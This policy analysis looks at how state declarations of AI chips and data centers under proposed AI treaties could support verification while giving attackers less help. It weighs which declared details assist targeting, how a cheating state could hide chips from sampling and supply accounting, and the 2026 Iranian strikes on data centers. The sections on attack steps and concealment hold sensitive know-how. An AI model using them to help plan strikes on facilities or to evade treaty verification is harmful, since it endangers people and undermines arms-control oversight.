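# Designing AI compute declarations to limit their value for targeting

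## What a compute declaration contains and how it is checked

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of the AI chips it holds and the data centers that house them. Several proposed agreements on AI would require one, so that governments can check that others are not training AI systems beyond an agreed limit. But a rival that receives the addresses, sizes and floor plans of all of a country's large data centers has much of what it needs to bomb, sabotage or hack them.

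States could write the declaration so that it reveals less. They could report a national total without locations, name regions instead of coordinates, or share the details only with an inspectorate, the international body that receives declarations and sends inspectors. They could also delay releasing the details, or publish a cryptographic code that commits them to the details now and lets inspectors check them later. Each choice makes some kind of checking harder. Which kind depends on what a full declaration would contain and how it would be tested.

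No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. They say the political will to adopt it does not exist. The deadlines, thresholds and institutions in their draft and in the other schemes for counting AI chips are proposals.

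### Why agreements would count chips

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, proposals usually count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. An AI data center is a building, or part of one, that houses thousands of these chips and the electrical equipment, network cabling and cooling plant they need.

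AI chips are easier to track than algorithms and trained models, which are files that people can copy and hide. The chips are physical objects, they are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and they come from very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors can therefore check compliance with a rule about training by tracking chips. If they can account for nearly every AI chip and show that it is doing permitted work, nobody has enough chips left to break the rule in secret.

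*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Better methods of distributed training may also let several distant buildings operate as one data center. But the proposed registry would still record each chip's location.

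### What the main proposals ask states to declare

In the low-tech version of Scher and Thiergart's scheme, each country reports where its AI data centers are, counts the chips inside, and keeps a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Owners register with a central regulator and update the entry when a chip changes owners. Inspectors visit the reported sites and look for a random sample of the chips listed at each one. Cameras and perimeter controls guard against anyone removing chips afterwards.

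Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Suppose a site reports 100,000 chips and 5 percent of them are somewhere else. An inspector who looks for *n* randomly chosen serial numbers will find every chip in place with probability 0.95 to the power *n*, so 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance takes about 300 checks. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site. The operator has to fix the list before the inspector picks the sample, since otherwise the operator could adjust the list to fit.

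The MIRI draft is stricter and covers every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state must gather such clusters into declared facilities and send a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate in this design. (The draft also discusses a staged timetable that begins with the largest clusters.) The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects, the links that join many chips into one machine. States renew it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the inspectorate certifies its destruction. Inspectors would also continuously monitor what the chips are doing, in person, through cameras, or by measuring power and network traffic.

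The draft's confidentiality rule has a very large exception. Article X requires the inspectorate to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But a later paragraph of the same article requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including registers and inspection results, without filtering or withholding any of it. The precautions might keep a third country's register from the public and from most other members, but the United States and China each receive their chief rival's full register. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that both powers will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and they are probably right. Article VII lets sensitive facilities restrict foreign inspectors'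 access, but Article V makes no similar allowance for the register.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a state declares its large-scale uses of computing power, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. A government or third party then checks that the declared uses are what the state claims and obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. The authors would prefer states to report through technology that protects confidential material, but they mainly have models, data and code in mind. Their scheme still depends on someone knowing where the data centers are.

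None of the three proposals is designed around hiding a building's address. Scher and Thiergart come closest when they remark that chips that can attest their position by signal timing might reveal only a general area.

### What one site entry would hold

A site entry is the part of a declaration that describes one data center. No proposal provides a template for it, but their requirements can be combined into one. The owner field comes from Scher and Thiergart's registry; location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects come from MIRI's Article V; and the use of the chips comes from Baker and colleagues and from the declared workloads in MIRI's Article VII. An inspector would also need to know the site's power supply to compare its electricity consumption with its chip count. Declaring a site's layout has a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic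 arms, which included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

Ways of writing such entries are easier to compare with an example. State A, an invented country, holds 2,000,000 H100-equivalents at 30 sites in five regions.

| Region | Sites | Capacity of each site (H100-equivalents) | Regional total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | one of 250,000, five of 20,000 | 350,000 |
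| 2 | 6 | one of 250,000, five of 20,000 | 350,000 |
| 3 | 6 | one of 250,000, five of 20,000 | 350,000 |
| 4 | 6 | one of 250,000, five of 20,000 | 350,000 |
| 5 | 6 | six of 100,000 | 600,000 |
| State A | 30 | | 2,000,000 |

Capacity is very unevenly spread. The four largest sites hold half of it, and the twenty smallest hold a fifth.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if its entries are true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Suppose State A declares thirty sites but omits a thirty-first with 20,000 H100-equivalents. All thirty entries can be accurate, including every serial number, and every routine inspection will find no discrepancies. Sampling the declared chips, however large the sample, cannot reveal chips at an undeclared site.

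The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the draft's own rates, an omitted cluster equal to only 1 percent of the declared total would reach that limit in about 14 hours.

Completeness is harder to check than correctness. An inspector can check that an entry is correct by going to the listed address and comparing what is there with the declaration, but confirming that nothing was left out requires searching the whole country. A state that means to cheat will also choose the method least likely to get it caught, as Baker and colleagues point out, so a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. If it does fail, inspectors are watching only the chips that states chose to declare. Across eight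 proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found more attention to controlling known chips than to finding unknown ones.

The standard remedy is a challenge inspection, which is requested at a place suspected of undeclared activity. Under Scher and colleagues' Article X, a state must open such a place within 24 hours, but no state has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. Each visit needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. An inspectorate must also have a specific place in mind before it can request an inspection, and its suspicion has to come from evidence that the inspected state did not supply. Testing a declaration against such evidence is called cross-checking.

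### Evidence from outside the declaration

Satellite images are the obvious source because taking them requires no permission. They can reveal large sites by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits on roughly 2,000 square meters. That combination is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten use a survey of American commercial buildings in which 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of the rest. Smaller facilities are harder to identify, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts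 and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of these.

An analyst checking a declared site against an image needs its coordinates, or at least a small area to search. An analyst looking for undeclared sites can scan the whole country without the declaration, but must then exclude the declared sites, which also requires their locations.

A data center appears in electricity records as a high load that hardly varies between day and night. Aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so the load alone does not identify an AI site. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, State A's fifth region should draw about 600 megawatts for AI, and a checker could in principle compare that figure with regional supply without knowing any addresses. To attribute a load to one building, the checker would need to know the building's grid connection. The records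 belong to utilities that answer to State A's government, which limits their independence as evidence. Satellite images of transmission lines can partly substitute for them.

A checker can use production and sales records to add up the chips that manufacturers sold into a country and compare the sum with the declared total, without knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. They think further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. It is fifty times the size of State A's imaginary thirty-first site. Smuggling makes the totals even less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that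 between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Tracking chips from the factory onward would resolve the uncertainty for new chips, but not for those that existed when the agreement began.

A whistleblower supplies the location, so the inspectorate only has to check whether it is on its list. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programs because they are simple and nearly ready to use, but concede that their effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The MIRI draft, by contrast, rates whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers at every cluster size, down to 16 H100-equivalents. That rating is hard to reconcile with Koopmanschap and Barten's observation that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

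Intelligence agencies combine all of these sources with intercepted communications, hacking and informants. Article X of the MIRI draft protects part of this work by forbidding states to obstruct one another's satellites and other remote sensing, or to deliberately conceal things from them. An agency that has already found a data center needs the declaration only to compare it with its own list. But outsiders can seldom verify an agency's claims. Baker and colleagues still count national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, and rank satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

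### How detection falls with size

Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find clusters of different sizes and which methods help a foreign verifier. Their figures are judgments offered as a basis for negotiation. The last column shows how long a cluster would take to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold for the draft's ban.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Difficulty of finding it | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Time to reach the ban |
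|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | very useful | very useful | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | very useful | very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | unclear | somewhat useful | not rated useful | 12 days |
| 100 | may become quite difficult below this size | not rated useful | not rated useful | 117 days |
| 16 (reporting threshold) | likely to be challenging | not rated useful | not rated useful | 2 years |

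Koopmanschap and Barten also put the turning point at about 10,000. They warn that their estimate rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide facilities. If a state were trying, they would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

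The sea floor is one possible hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a submerged site big enough for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, especially if the chip supply were also controlled. Finding the finished site would be much harder. Underground sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once built, but a builder can pass off the digging as mining or civil works.

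All thirty of State A's declared sites are above the 10,000 mark. If State A has not disguised them, a competent foreign agency can probably find them all without a declaration.

### Three tests for any declaration

Three criteria apply to every way of writing State A's declaration. Inspectability is whether inspectors can still reach each site and compare its entry with what they find there. Cross-checking is whether outsiders can still test the declaration, especially for omissions, against evidence that State A did not supply. Exposure is how much the declaration helps an attacker choose, find or damage a site, given what the attacker already knew.

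A full register with coordinates, serial numbers and floor plans, sent to every member state, supports inspection and cross-checking as well as any document could, but it also exposes the sites more than any other. The MIRI drafters even count some of that exposure as an advantage, because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, though State A would disagree. How much the register exposes depends on what the rival already knew, and the coordinates of a 250,000-chip site add little for a rival that watched by satellite while State A built it.

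## Which declared details help an attacker

To knock out part of State A's computing power, a rival must choose a site, find it, damage it, and judge whether the damage was enough. Each step requires different information, and a site entry contains some for each. For State A's largest sites, the address is probably among the least useful details to an attacker, even though it looks like the most dangerous.

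### The steps of an attack

An attacker chooses a site for the effect its loss would have, so capacity figures help directly. An attacker who knows which four of State A's sites hold half its chips can halve the total with four successful attacks, rather than the roughly fifteen needed when picking sites blindly. But capacity figures are not always enough to choose a target. Region 5 has six sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and an attacker who wants to stop a particular training run there has to know which site is running it. An entry describing each site's work would provide that information.

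An attacker needs coordinates to find a site. A rival with satellites already has them for State A's largest campuses, but declaring the coordinates of a small or disguised site could reveal a target the rival might not otherwise find.

An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A plan of the power and cooling equipment therefore lets an attacker aim at a few truck-sized targets instead of a whole campus. Satellite images show some of this equipment because it stands outdoors, but they don't show which transformer feeds which hall or how much spare capacity backs it up.

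An attacker who disables chips by hacking will find it hard to judge the damage, because the building is still intact, whereas a burned roof is easy to assess. Under the MIRI draft's rules for renewing registers and certifying destroyed chips, State A's next register would show the attacker how many chips the attack had destroyed.

Declaring when a training run will take place can also help an attacker. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China each declare any large training run in advance. With that notice, an attacker could wait to strike until months of work were at stake, although saved copies of the partly trained model would limit the loss.

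The table applies this to one of State A's 250,000-chip sites and a rival with good satellites. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Declared detail | Step it serves | What the rival can learn without it | Gain from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | finding | almost everything | small |
| Capacity | choosing | a rough figure from cooling and power equipment, less about the age of the chips | moderate |
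| Work the chips do | choosing | little | large |
| Dates of a training run | choosing the moment | little | large |
| Power and cooling layout | damaging | the outdoor equipment, but not how it connects | large |
| Updated chip counts | judging the damage | visible destruction only | large after a cyberattack |

### Missiles, saboteurs and hackers

An attacker's gain from a declared detail also depends on the method of attack. The research organization RAND compared methods in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study of whether public maps and databases help people attack sites in the United States. A missile that steers itself needs an exact aiming point before launch. An operator watching through a drone's camera can correct the aim in flight. Wide-area weapons, such as nuclear ones, need very little detail about the target.

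Saboteurs on the ground need the most detail. RAND lists what they would want to know, including how thick the walls are, where the guards stand, whether a reaction force is nearby and whether there is a ditch to hide in. No proposed compute declaration would include guard rosters, but a floor plan would reveal some of the other details.

The owner, chip types and network equipment listed in a declaration are useful to a hacker because they suggest whose staff to deceive and which software to study. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. It also notes that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. The street address hardly matters to a hacker, so omitting it while still naming the operator and hardware would make a missile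 strike slightly harder to plan but would not hinder hacking.

RAND points out that attackers who lack the plans to place a small charge precisely can instead use a weapon with a larger area of effect or attack a less defended part of the complex. Withholding one field from a declaration may therefore only change how they attack, although the alternative may cost more or be harder to deny.

### Exposure as a gain over prior knowledge

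Exposure counts only what a declaration adds to an attacker's knowledge, so even a very useful detail adds no exposure if the attacker already has it from another source. RAND built its study around the same distinction, asking first whether each piece of information was useful to an attacker and then whether it was unique, meaning hard to get from other sources or by going to look.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American government with maps and imagery, commissioned the study after federal agencies hurriedly removed information from their websites following the attacks of September 11, 2001. RAND's analysts searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programs and offices that published geographic information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. They also sampled more than 300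 sources outside the federal government, including company pages, county map servers and a scuba diving website that described conditions around offshore oil platforms.

| Assessment | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first sight | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

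The steep drop between the first two rows came from adding experts on targeting. Experts on maps made the first assessment alone, then made the second with the targeting experts, who thought most of the material was of little or no use. Of the 36 useful datasets, about 85 percent helped to locate a target and only about 22 percent helped to plan an attack (some did both).

RAND concluded that information for selecting and locating targets is abundant, while the detailed, current information needed to plan an attack is scarce. Restricting the first kind is therefore unlikely to hinder attackers much. The study makes an exception for little-known weak points, such as a particular choke point in a power grid.

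The low counts are a poor reason to publish a compute register, because the 629 datasets were ones that agencies had already been willing to publish. A full site entry would contain what RAND found to be scarce, such as the layout of internal equipment, and State A would vouch for its accuracy. The study also left out what an attacker might learn by combining sources, and a register would do that combining for them. The two tests still apply well to a register, and they suggest that the coordinates of large sites are less of a concern than how the equipment inside fits together.

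### Counting the candidates

For the steps of choosing and finding, it is possible to put a number on exposure. The candidate set is the group of sites that fit what the attacker knows. If it has *N* equally likely members, the attacker's uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Exposure is then the uncertainty before the declaration minus the uncertainty after it:

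exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* before) − log<sub>2</sub>(*N* after)

Suppose a rival has learned that State A is conducting an important training run somewhere in region 5. It has found all six sites by satellite but cannot tell them apart. Its uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub>(6), about 2.6 bits.

- If State A declares the six sets of coordinates, the rival still has six candidates. Exposure is zero.
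- If State A declares that only two of the sites have the network equipment for such a run, one bit of uncertainty remains. Exposure is about 1.6 bits.
- If State A declares which site is doing the training, no uncertainty remains. Exposure is the full 2.6 bits.

A rival that had found none of the sites would gain a great deal from their coordinates, so measuring how much a declaration exposes requires an assumption about what the attacker already knows.

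Candidate sites are often not equally likely. In region 1, one site has 250,000 H100-equivalents and five have 20,000 each. If the rival thinks the chance of finding the run at a site is proportional to the site's capacity, the large site has a 71 percent chance and each small one about 6 percent. The general formula for uncertainty is the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) over all the sites, where *p* is each site's probability. For region 1 this is about 1.5 bits, about the same as for three equally likely sites. The training run is therefore much less well hidden in region 1 than in region 5, although both regions have six sites.

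Statisticians use a similar count when protecting people in public datasets. In *Multiple imputation for sharing precise geographies in public use data*, Wang and Reiter (2012) replaced people's true locations with simulated ones and counted how many of 2,670 actual locations remained reasonable guesses for a given person. A higher count meant a lower risk. They also measured the distance between an intruder's best guess and the true location. Both measures required them to assume what the intruder already knew.

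Bits don't measure the resources an attack takes or how hard a site is to disable. A rival with six missiles to spare can hit all six sites in region 5 without knowing which one matters, so 2.6 bits of uncertainty protect State A better against an expensive sabotage operation than against a large air force. Declaring a cooling plan leaves the number of candidate sites unchanged, but if the plan lets an attacker shut a site down with one hit instead of four, it helps the attacker as much as a fourfold cut in candidates would. Declaring when a run takes place can also help an attacker without changing the number of candidates.

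### The strikes of March 2026

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon said a drone had landed near it, while *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site, and describes the attacks as the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime.

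Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of further targets about ten days later. TradingPedia's *Iran-Linked Media Flags Big Tech Sites as Regional Targets* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, counts around 30 sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The sites included data centers, offices and a development center, in places such as Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Tel Aviv. Tasnim justified many of its choices by citing the sites' roles in AI or cloud computing. The list included both of the Emirati data centers that Iran had already hit.

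Amazon does not normally disclose even how many data centers it has. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company says only that they are grouped in 39 geographic regions, three of them in the Middle East. Iran was still able to hit the two Emirati sites, without any treaty declaration to guide it. The case therefore supports the view that withholding the addresses of large, well-known data centers gives little protection against a state with drones and a motive to attack.

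Iran seems to have known much less about what the data centers did. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States ran military work there, since cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where each client's work runs. The Revolutionary Guards told state media that they attacked to find out what role the facilities played in supporting the enemy's military. That may be an excuse made up afterwards, but if it is true, Iran used drones to get information that one line of a site entry would have provided.

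This ignorance may not have mattered to Iran. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to disrupt daily life, and almost any large American data center would serve either purpose. Georgia Tech adds that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries and may have hit these buildings just because it could. An attacker trying to stop a particular training run would care far more about what a data center was used for, and the March strikes provide no evidence about how such an attacker would use a declaration. They also provide no evidence about hidden sites, because a data center that Iran failed to find would not appear in any list of those it struck.

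Amazon supplied part of the damage assessment itself when it reported on its public status page, within two days, that the strikes had caused structural damage, cut power and led to water damage from firefighting. Later attacks followed, and in July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the remaining buildings of an Amazon data center, according to 每经网's *伊朗称袭击美国亚马逊公司一数据中心* (2026), a report on the website of China's National Business Daily. If the claim is accurate, someone had judged the earlier damage insufficient. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* indicates that outsiders could check that month's claims with satellite images, and Iran presumably could too.

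The threat has since extended to unfinished sites. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports that Iran's top security official told CNN in November that Tehran would target AI facilities under construction in the Middle East if the war resumed. Declaring each new site's opening date would help such an attacker schedule strikes, though satellites already show most of the construction.

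### Should a declaration limit exposure at all?

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. It has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. For many weapons no level of access does both, so there is no agreement. Daley illustrates the problem with the test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

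Applying the argument to AI, Daley writes that a monitor checking a training run might learn how fast a state can mobilize its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. All of these would help an attacker choose targets. He writes that the trade-off is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building, and in an AI data center they can share the same chips.

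In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are less concerned about visits. They observe that an inspector who walks past racks of AI chips learns little of value, unlike one who walks through a weapons plant, and they advise states to build data centers away from more sensitive installations. This addresses the worry about secrets better than the one about targeting, because an inspector can still learn where the transformers are.

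Under the heading "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content," Harack and colleagues recommend building in public the hardware and software used for checking, so that anyone can look for flaws. They want the tests for AI models kept private so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. "Infrastructure" here refers to the checking tools, and they do not argue there for publishing a data center's location or layout. Elsewhere they envisage rules under which a military could prove compliance without revealing where its chips are.

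Hendrycks and colleagues make the case for leaving data centers exposed. They expect states to see a rival's bid for superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to their survival, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. Since every government can foresee this, none has much reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

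The standoff depends on rivals being able to strike each other's data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. They would like states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear attack. They also recommend building far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They do not discuss how to word a declaration, but their reasoning implies that hiding the largest sites would weaken the standoff much as burying them would.

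A defender of secrecy can reply that the threat already works without a register. If State A's rival can find and hit every large site today, a list of transformers adds nothing to deterrence and makes an attack easier. The list would be just as useful to an attacker with some other motive, and Iran's reasons for hitting Amazon had little to do with superintelligence. The rival might even be the one seeking dominance, and use the register to cripple State A's permitted computing before racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the rival's own data centers would be just as open to retaliation, but this holds only if State A can still retaliate after the first strike. Daley raises a more basic doubt. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, and a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

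The deterrence argument is stronger when applied to a data center's function. A rival that knows where State A's data centers are but not what they do may attack all of them to be safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data center that merely runs consumer services. Declaring the function of a harmless site could lower the chance of attack, even though it gives the attacker more information. Declaring the function of the one site in region 5 with the important training run would raise that chance. State A could not protect that site by withholding only its function, since the rival would notice which of the six entries was blank.

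Reporting only whether a site complies might avoid some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether it is building a prohibited model, though they call the idea speculative. Daley asks for channels that separate the proof of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn, and doubts that anyone has shown this can work against a determined state. If such channels did work, all six sites in region 5 might receive the same verdict, and the rival could not use the verdicts to narrow down its six candidates.

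A rival that wants to threaten a site as a deterrent must be able to identify and reach it, and a rival that wants reassurance must know that the work inside is permitted. Neither side of the dispute therefore gives a reason to send floor plans to every government. Only the people who check the building against its entry need details such as the layout of its cooling pipes.

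## Declaring a national total without site locations

State A could declare only its national total of 2,000,000 H100-equivalents and withhold the addresses, capacities and cooling plans of its thirty sites. A rival could not use that total to target the sites, but inspectors would not know which buildings to visit, so other states would need another way to check the number.

### How a state would arrive at the figure

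Every operator would still report in full, but only to State A's own government. A ministry would collect each site's chip models, quantities and serial numbers. It would remove duplicates, since a chip's owner and the company housing it might both report it, then convert the rest to H100-equivalents and add them up. The other parties to the agreement would receive only the sum. The ministry would keep the full register, which a foreign intelligence service could try to steal.

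The European Union collects data center figures in a similar way for its energy policy. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a European Commission regulation of 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report individually to a European database, and the Commission publishes only aggregates. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the regulation makes reporting annual from May 2025. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the threshold corresponds to roughly 500 chips, a fortieth of State A's smallest site. An agreement on AI could use the same two-level structure, but it would need to count AI chips, which the European scheme does not do. It would also need to cover data centers that serve only defense and civil protection, which the European scheme exempts and a rival would especially want to include.

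State A could split its total by chip model. Chipmakers' sales records list models, so a checker could compare the declared number of each model with the number sold, whereas a single sum in H100-equivalents could hide an error in one model behind an opposite error in another. State A could also split the total by size class, declaring for instance that four sites above 200,000 H100-equivalents together hold 1,000,000. A rival that had already identified the four biggest campuses by satellite would then know their exact average capacity and that there was no fifth site that large.

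Even an undivided total helps an attacker slightly. A rival could use it to work out what share of State A's computing power it would destroy by hitting the sites it knows. A rival that had found 29 sites could also subtract their estimated capacity from 2,000,000 and learn that it had missed a small one, although its error in measuring 29 buildings from outside would usually be far larger than the missing site's 20,000.

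### Testing the total against the supply of chips

An outside checker can estimate State A's holdings from the flow of chips into and out of the country:

holdings now = holdings at the start + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

The table uses invented values and assumes that State A makes no AI chips of its own.

| Item | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
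| Holdings at the start | 1,300,000 | ±180,000 |
| Imports since then, including smuggled chips | +900,000 | ±60,000 |
| Exports | −50,000 | ±20,000 |
| Retirements | −150,000 | ±60,000 |
| Holdings now | 2,000,000 | ±200,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 200,000, or 10 percent of the total. State A could therefore hold 200,000 H100-equivalents more than it declares, enough for two hidden sites of 100,000 each, without clearly contradicting the checker's estimate. At the rates in the MIRI draft, together they would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under an hour and a half.

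A state that cheats will also try to make each error lower the checker's estimate of how many chips it has. It will smuggle chips in, so that the checker underestimates imports, and report working chips as scrapped, so that the checker overestimates retirements. If all four errors in the table lower the estimate, they add up to 320,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the opening stock. Scher and Thiergart write that millions of AI chips already exist, that to their knowledge nobody has tracked them centrally, and that public estimates are often very uncertain. New chips are easier to count because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones, so the estimate should improve as old chips wear out. Suppose that after some years the error in the opening stock has shrunk to 18,000 and the other errors have halved. The combined uncertainty would then be about 47,000, still enough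 to hide two sites of 20,000.

Sales records also tend to name a buyer rather than a building, and Epoch AI usually traced chips only as far as the buyer. A cloud company that owns 500,000 chips may keep them in six countries, and the checker needs to know how many are in State A. The agreement would have to settle whether a national total covers the chips on a state's territory or the chips its companies own.

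Retirements are probably the easiest item to check more strictly. State A could bring every chip it wants to write off to one disposal plant, where inspectors would check the serial numbers and watch the chips being shredded without learning where any data center is.

Satellite images are also less useful without a list of declared sites. To show that State A has left something out, an analyst has to estimate the capacity of every data center in the country and show that the sum exceeds the declaration. An undeclared thirty-first site of 20,000 would add 1 percent to the sum, much less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

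### Tagging the chips

Negotiators in the 1980s had a similar problem with mobile missiles. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a complete ban is easier to verify than a limit, because one sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation. Suppose inspectors see 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They cannot tell how many the country had at any one time, since missiles may have moved between visits. Inspecting every base on the same day would give the total, but it would also reveal where every missile was.

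Their solution is to issue one tag for each weapon the treaty allows and to fix the tags to the weapons. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons. An inspector who finds one missile without a valid tag has found a violation, even without knowing how many missiles there are or where the others are.

For State A, the inspectorate would issue tags for the chips that make up its 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, and an untagged AI chip would be illegal wherever it was found. Tagging on this scale would be new. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) considered tagging for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that might cover more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. State A alone could have over ten times as many chips.

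A tag has to be hard to copy and hard to move. Fetter and Garwin note that if a tank's tag were on its fender, a cheat could unbolt the fender and use it to pass one tank after another through a checkpoint. A tag on the turret works better because the turret is hard to remove and makes up much of the tank's value. For the same reason, an AI chip's tag belongs on the chip package rather than the server around it.

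Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already carry a secret cryptographic key that could serve as a tag. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably can't protect that key from the most capable states, and anyone who extracts it can make another chip pass for the tagged one. Designing better-protected chips would probably take at least two years. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisits an alternative called the buddy tag, which stays beside a warhead instead of being attached to it. An operator that doesn't want a foreign device fixed to its servers might prefer something similar.

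Fetter and Garwin also require that a tag not help the other side locate weapons in real time. A serial number that an inspector reads with a handheld scanner meets this condition, but a key that answers queries over the internet might not.

### What sampling can and cannot find

Inspectors do not have to read every tag, because random sampling works for untagged chips as it does for missing ones. If a fraction *f* have no tag and inspectors examine *n*, their chance of finding at least one is

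1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5 percent of the chips are untagged and inspectors examine 60, the chance of finding at least one untagged chip is again about 95 percent. But *f* is the untagged share of only the chips that inspectors could have picked, so it is zero if State A keeps its 200,000 untagged chips in two buildings that inspectors never enter.

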